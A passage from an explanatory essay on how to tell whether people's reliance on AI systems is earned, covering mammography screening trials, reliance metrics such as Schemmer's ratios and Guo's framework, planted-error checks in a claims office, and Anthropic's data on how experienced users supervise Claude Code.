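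PRAIM kept every check, but its data help show what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the examinations tagged normal. The AI group had 154,891 of these examinations. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one per 95 recalls, compared with one per seven recalls across the whole AI group.

In a simulation where nobody read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and the recall rate was 15.0% lower. But 20 is only the number of cancers that radiologists noticed. If the AI and both radiologists missed a cancer, it would not appear in these figures until the woman developed symptoms or came back for another screening. Errors that officers in the claims office overlook would also be missing from its figures at first.

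Radiologists also rejected the safety net's advice in 1,156 of the 2,233 cases where it appeared. They may have spared those women unnecessary tests or missed some cancers. Eisemann and colleagues left this question and the rate of interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years.

The study's AI software was also updated ten times along the way, and three of those updates replaced the underlying models, so the results describe a series of versions. According to Inside Precision Medicine, Alexander Katalinic, one of the researchers, thought AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for mammograms tagged normal. That would be a sensible next stage, with a random sample of those mammograms still going to two readers.

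### What would persuade radiologists

Radiologists say they want much the same evidence. *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (Goh, Ng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore who had each read at least 500 mammograms with AI help. The radiologists rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they would be in an AI given various kinds of support.

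| Support for the AI | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Tests on local data | 9.3 |
| Agreement with national screening guidelines | 8.8 |
| The vendor's own analyses | 5.8 |

The survey covered only 17 people, all from one department, and 13 of them were still in training. But the respondents' doubts about vendors' figures fit what happened in London, where a threshold based on older British data made the AI flag far too many women.

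*Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2024) surveyed Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021, before MASAI had any results. Of the 47 who replied, 25 said they would trust an AI's assessments to a high or somewhat high degree, and many said more information would help them judge whether to trust them.

Radiologists in Jovanović and colleagues' focus groups thought AI should only ever assist people. Good evidence may persuade radiologists who hold this view to give up the second reading, but not the first.

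A local test can also reassure people more than it should. At a typical rate of seven cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital that tries an AI on 1,000 mammograms will see about seven cancers. Even if the AI finds them all, it could miss up to 35% of cancers in the long run. To be reasonably sure that it misses no more than 10%, the hospital would need 29 cancers without a miss, or about 4,000 mammograms. It could reach 29 sooner by testing the AI on old mammograms from women it now knows had cancer, as long as it includes mammograms on which its own radiologists missed the cancer.

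## How to tell whether staff reliance follows the evidence

A good record shows that officers can rely on the claims software for regular claims, but it doesn't show why they have stopped checking those claims. They may have seen the results, but they may also be tired, or have a manager who wants the backlog cleared. The reason determines what they will do if the software gets worse.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Earned reliance applies the same idea to behaviour. It results from the system's observed performance, so it would change if that performance changed.

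| Why officers stopped checking | What would make them start again |
|---|---|
| The adjudicated results were good | Worse results |
| Habit | Perhaps nothing, until an error causes trouble |
| Pressure to close claims | A lighter workload or a different manager |
| Fatigue | A rest |

An officer doesn't need to have studied the results herself. Suppose she joined after the error review and accepts regular claims because the office's written rule allows it. Her reliance is still earned if the office would change the rule when the results got worse and she would follow the new rule. If the office would keep the rule whatever the results, she is relying on the software out of obedience.

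### Use, overrides and trust scores

All four reasons in the table lead to more use of the software and fewer overrides, so usage and override figures can't be used to distinguish between them. The radiologists who, each year, rejected fewer of the blood clots an AI reported could have been learning or giving up.

Trust scores have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report greater reliance on it, although the correlation was weak (0.26). Those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. If the same happened in the claims office, persuading officers to read payslips could lower their trust scores even though they were checking more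 carefully. The study doesn't show whether reading the evidence made people more sceptical or sceptical people read more of it.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues turn their four outcomes into two ratios. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right:

relative AI reliance = rightly switching ÷ (rightly switching + wrongly holding).

Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong:

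relative self-reliance = rightly holding ÷ (rightly holding + wrongly switching).

Suppose a team of officers answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about eligibility, recording each answer before seeing the software's. They disagree with the software on 60. An adjudicator finds that the officers' first answer was wrong on 40 of these and the software's on 20. The officers switched to the software's answer in 10 of the 40 cases where they were wrong, so their relative AI reliance is 25%. They kept their own answer in 18 of the 20 cases where they were right, so their relative self-reliance is 90%. Their final answers are right in 28 of the 60 disagreements.

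The table compares this cautious team with two others facing the same 60 disagreements. The last column shows how many answers each team would get right, on average, if it switched as often as it did but chose the cases at random.

| Team | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers | Right answers if switching at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 40 (25%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 28 | 24 |
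| Accepts everything | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 40 | 40 |
| Selective | 30 of 40 (75%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 47 | 31 |

Only the selective team clearly showed that it could tell good advice from bad. The cautious team did slightly better than chance, but a difference of four answers could easily be luck. The team that accepted everything used no judgement, yet it got more answers right than the cautious team.

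Selective teams may be uncommon. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people in experiments often cannot distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice, and that explanations have rarely helped as much as researchers hoped.

Simpler measures would rank these teams inaccurately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that measure only whether people with an AI do better than people alone. The cautious team would pass that test because it got 28 answers right with the software and would have got 20 without it, even though it would have got 40 by accepting all of the software's answers.

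*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two other common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. If nobody abandoned an answer that already matched the system's, the agreement fractions would be 95.2% for the cautious team, 97.3% for the selective team and 100% for the team that accepted everything. The switch fractions would be 20%, 55% and 100%. Both measures are highest for the team that accepted everything, so a manager who tried to raise either one would be rewarding officers for accepting the system's answers without thinking.

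Reporting only one of Schemmer's ratios is also misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

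The ratios are harder to use at work than in an experiment. Asking officers to answer every claim before seeing the software's answer would bring back the duplicated work, so an office should do this only on a sample. Even then, the software may have influenced an officer's first answer. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with an AI's help, and found that an AI trained on too many dengue cases disrupted their ability to rely on it appropriately. They also noticed that repeated use of an AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. After a year with the claims software, an officer might average a claimant's earnings out of habit. She and the software would then make the same mistake, and the claim would not count in either ratio.

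The two ratios also leave out cases where the person and the system both start with a wrong answer and the person then finds the right one, so an office that used only these ratios would miss this benefit. In the quiz tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams reached a correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither the players nor the AIs had one at first.

### Accepting a system that is usually right

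Both ratios score an acceptance by whether the answer was right, which can be unfair. Suppose the software is right on 95% of yes-or-no claims and an officer working alone is right on 80%. Their errors are independent, and nothing in the file shows which of the software's answers are wrong. Over 1,000 claims they will disagree on about 230, and the software will be right on 190, or 83%. The officer should therefore always accept its answer, which gives her 950 right answers instead of 800.

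But her relative self-reliance is zero, because she switched to the software's answer on all 40 claims where she was right and it was wrong. The older count is stricter, recording over-reliance on all 50 of the software's errors. Schemmer and colleagues designed their ratios for systems whose errors follow a pattern that people can learn, so a low score indicates a fault in someone's reliance only if there was a pattern to notice.

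Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging reliance by outcomes also leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who examine the individual errors in such experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on the AI too much.

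Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the probability that they follow the system when its answer differs from their own. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information and always chooses the answer with the better expected result. Someone over-relies if they follow the system more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. Accepting the system's answer therefore doesn't count as a fault if it was sensible at the time, even if the answer turned out to be wrong.

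They then divide the person's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could achieve while following the system exactly as often as the person did.

Suppose the three teams' files contain enough information to settle all 60 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would then switch 40 times and get every answer right. The cautious team switched only 12 times, so it could have got at most 32 right (12 by switching and 20 by holding).

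| Team | Switches | Best score with that many switches | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Accepts everything | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Selective | 33 | 53 | 47 | 7 | 6 |

Most of the cautious team's lost answers came from switching too rarely, so the team would probably benefit from learning how often the software is right. The selective team would gain about as much from choosing better as from switching more. The zero for the team that accepted everything does not show skill, because a team that always switches has no choices to get wrong.

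Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admissions test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this reduced their performance very little, and far less than accepting its advice on the wrong questions did. People would therefore have gained more from knowing which questions the AI tended to get wrong than from being persuaded to trust it less.

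The size of that loss depends on what an ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues assume that the data fully revealed who was right on each question, which overstates the best possible score. They reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

In a reanalysed experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. In a workplace with a similar gap, training staff to judge when to rely on the AI would waste money.

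### Decisions without a clear right answer

Guo and colleagues' method requires someone to know what counts as a good result. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions don't meet this requirement. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but that doesn't show whether taking the shorter path was a good idea, or whether the hiker should have waited or turned back.

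Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust is a useful aim only when people know the options, the possible consequences and what they want. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works well because these are already settled, and only when they are.

The objection is strong in child welfare. A call screener may accept that a family's risk score is accurate and still reasonably disagree about what to do that night, so the share of high scores she follows is a poor measure of her judgement. The objection is much weaker in the claims office, where payslips and the benefit rules determine the correct payment. Even a difficult decision usually includes some questions with definite answers, such as whether the score used the family's real records, and an agency can test how staff respond to errors on those questions.

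Benk and Sokol also acknowledge that it is hard to judge decisions without considering their results. Few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however well the hiker had thought about it.

### Whether checks remain where the errors are

When decisions have right answers, an office can start by looking at which checks staff have dropped. Suppose two offices use the same software on the same claims, and each cuts its re-checks from 1,000 a week to 200.

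| Office | Claims with irregular income checked | Regular claims checked | Errors caught | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective office | 100 of 100 | 100 of 900 | 9.6 | £1,920 |
| Indiscriminate office | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 3.2 | £640 |

Both offices spend £600 a week on checks, and a report on the total number of checks would show the same improvement in each. But officers in the selective office kept checking where the software's record was poor, while those in the indiscriminate office cut checks equally everywhere, as tired or hurried people might.

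The office can also ask officers which claims the software gets wrong most often and compare their answers with the record. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a system to be correct means having this knowledge. In their example, an AI is right only half the time, no better than guessing, but users learn which kinds of case it does better on. They can then trust it more on those cases, although its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

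An officer who can name the weak cases may still fail to check them. In the earlier experiment with Wikipedia questions, even people who had written an accurate rule about the AI often broke that rule. The office should therefore compare what officers say about the weak cases with the claims they check.

### Planted errors

Officers don't normally find out which errors they have missed, so the office can plant known errors. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether the screener notices. The claims office could take old claims with known answers, attach a wrong software decision to each and mix them with the week's work. Because the claims are old, no claimant would be waiting for the money.

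Suppose the office plants five errors a week for eight weeks among the claims with irregular income, and officers catch 32 of the 40. This suggests that they catch four in five errors, although the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Planting ten a week would halve the time needed, but errors would then appear in about 19% of these claims instead of 11%, which could make officers unusually alert or lead them to underrate the software.

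An officer who rejected every answer would catch all the planted errors, so the office should also plant claims where the software's answer looks odd but is right, and count how often officers wrongly change it. With both counts, the office can test for over-reliance and under-reliance without having officers record their own answer to every claim.

The office can plant some errors among the regular claims it selects for random re-checks, but it should not plant them among those that officers are supposed to accept unchecked under its own rule. Officers would miss nearly all of those errors by correctly following the rule.

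A technical fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test when it gave call screeners wrong risk scores. Their response showed that they could spot some of the faulty scores. But catching errors doesn't show why people check. An officer might check carefully only because she knows the office has planted errors.

### When performance gets worse

The most direct test of earned reliance is to change how well the system performs and see whether reliance changes too. Benk and Sokol describe this as the typical method in experiments. An office shouldn't make its software worse on real claims, but an update or fault will probably do so eventually. The office can then compare how often officers check the affected claims before and after the change, using unaffected claims to rule out other causes such as a busy month.

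The two offices that received the same apology from their supplier would provide a good test, because the earnings fault is gone in one and remains in the other. If reliance follows the evidence, officers in the office where the fault is gone will eventually check fewer claims with irregular income, while those in the other office will keep checking them.

The quiz tournaments offer some evidence that people respond in this way. Gor and colleagues found that an AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs more on topics where the AIs tended to be weak. The eight teams that gained from muting got 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting would have earned them. Still, only 9% of their decisions to mute came at the best moment. Most came too late, but 18% came too early, by about ten questions on average.

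Quiz players see an AI's wrong answer immediately and lose points for it, but a claims officer who has rightly stopped checking regular claims sees almost none of the software's errors. If an office's twenty officers re-check 100 random regular claims a week, each handles five. Even if the software's error rate tripled to 3%, a typical officer would find only about one error every eight weeks, while the whole group would find two or three a week. An officer's reliance can therefore follow the evidence only if the office shares the combined results.

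Sharing the results may not change how much officers rely on the system. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. After reporting a bad month, the office should count how many of the affected claims its officers check, instead of asking whether they have read the report.

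### Experienced users of a coding agent

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software. Users can approve each of the agent's actions beforehand, or let it work without approval and interrupt it when they want.

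People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every step to monitoring its work and intervening when necessary. If so, it resembles a move from duplicated work to targeted checks. But interruptions should increase somewhat even if people become no more watchful, because users who no longer approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. The Decoder, a news site, also reads the figures more cautiously, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more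 often".

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting a mistake. About 32% of interruptions provided missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic used its own AI to classify the reasons.

The growth in the longest turns fits earned reliance less well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they lengthened smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users were responding only to what the models could do, one would expect jumps at each new model release. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious work while the product improved, but growing habit could produce the same smooth increase.

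The other result comes from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex ones. One might expect the opposite if people concentrated their checks where errors were most likely. Anthropic notes that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work.

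The study is observational, so it can't show that experience caused the changes. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February, so a user would have needed nearly five sessions a day to reach 750. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent work alone from the start. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so some people may simply have taken time to change the setting.

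Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the claims office reached a similar one about its regular claims. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. The change may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, as it often does in radiology.

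Anthropic could test whether these users' reliance is earned by comparing how often they interrupt the agent when it is making a mistake and when it isn't. If experience mainly led users to interrupt more mistakes, that would be good evidence that they had learned when to step in.
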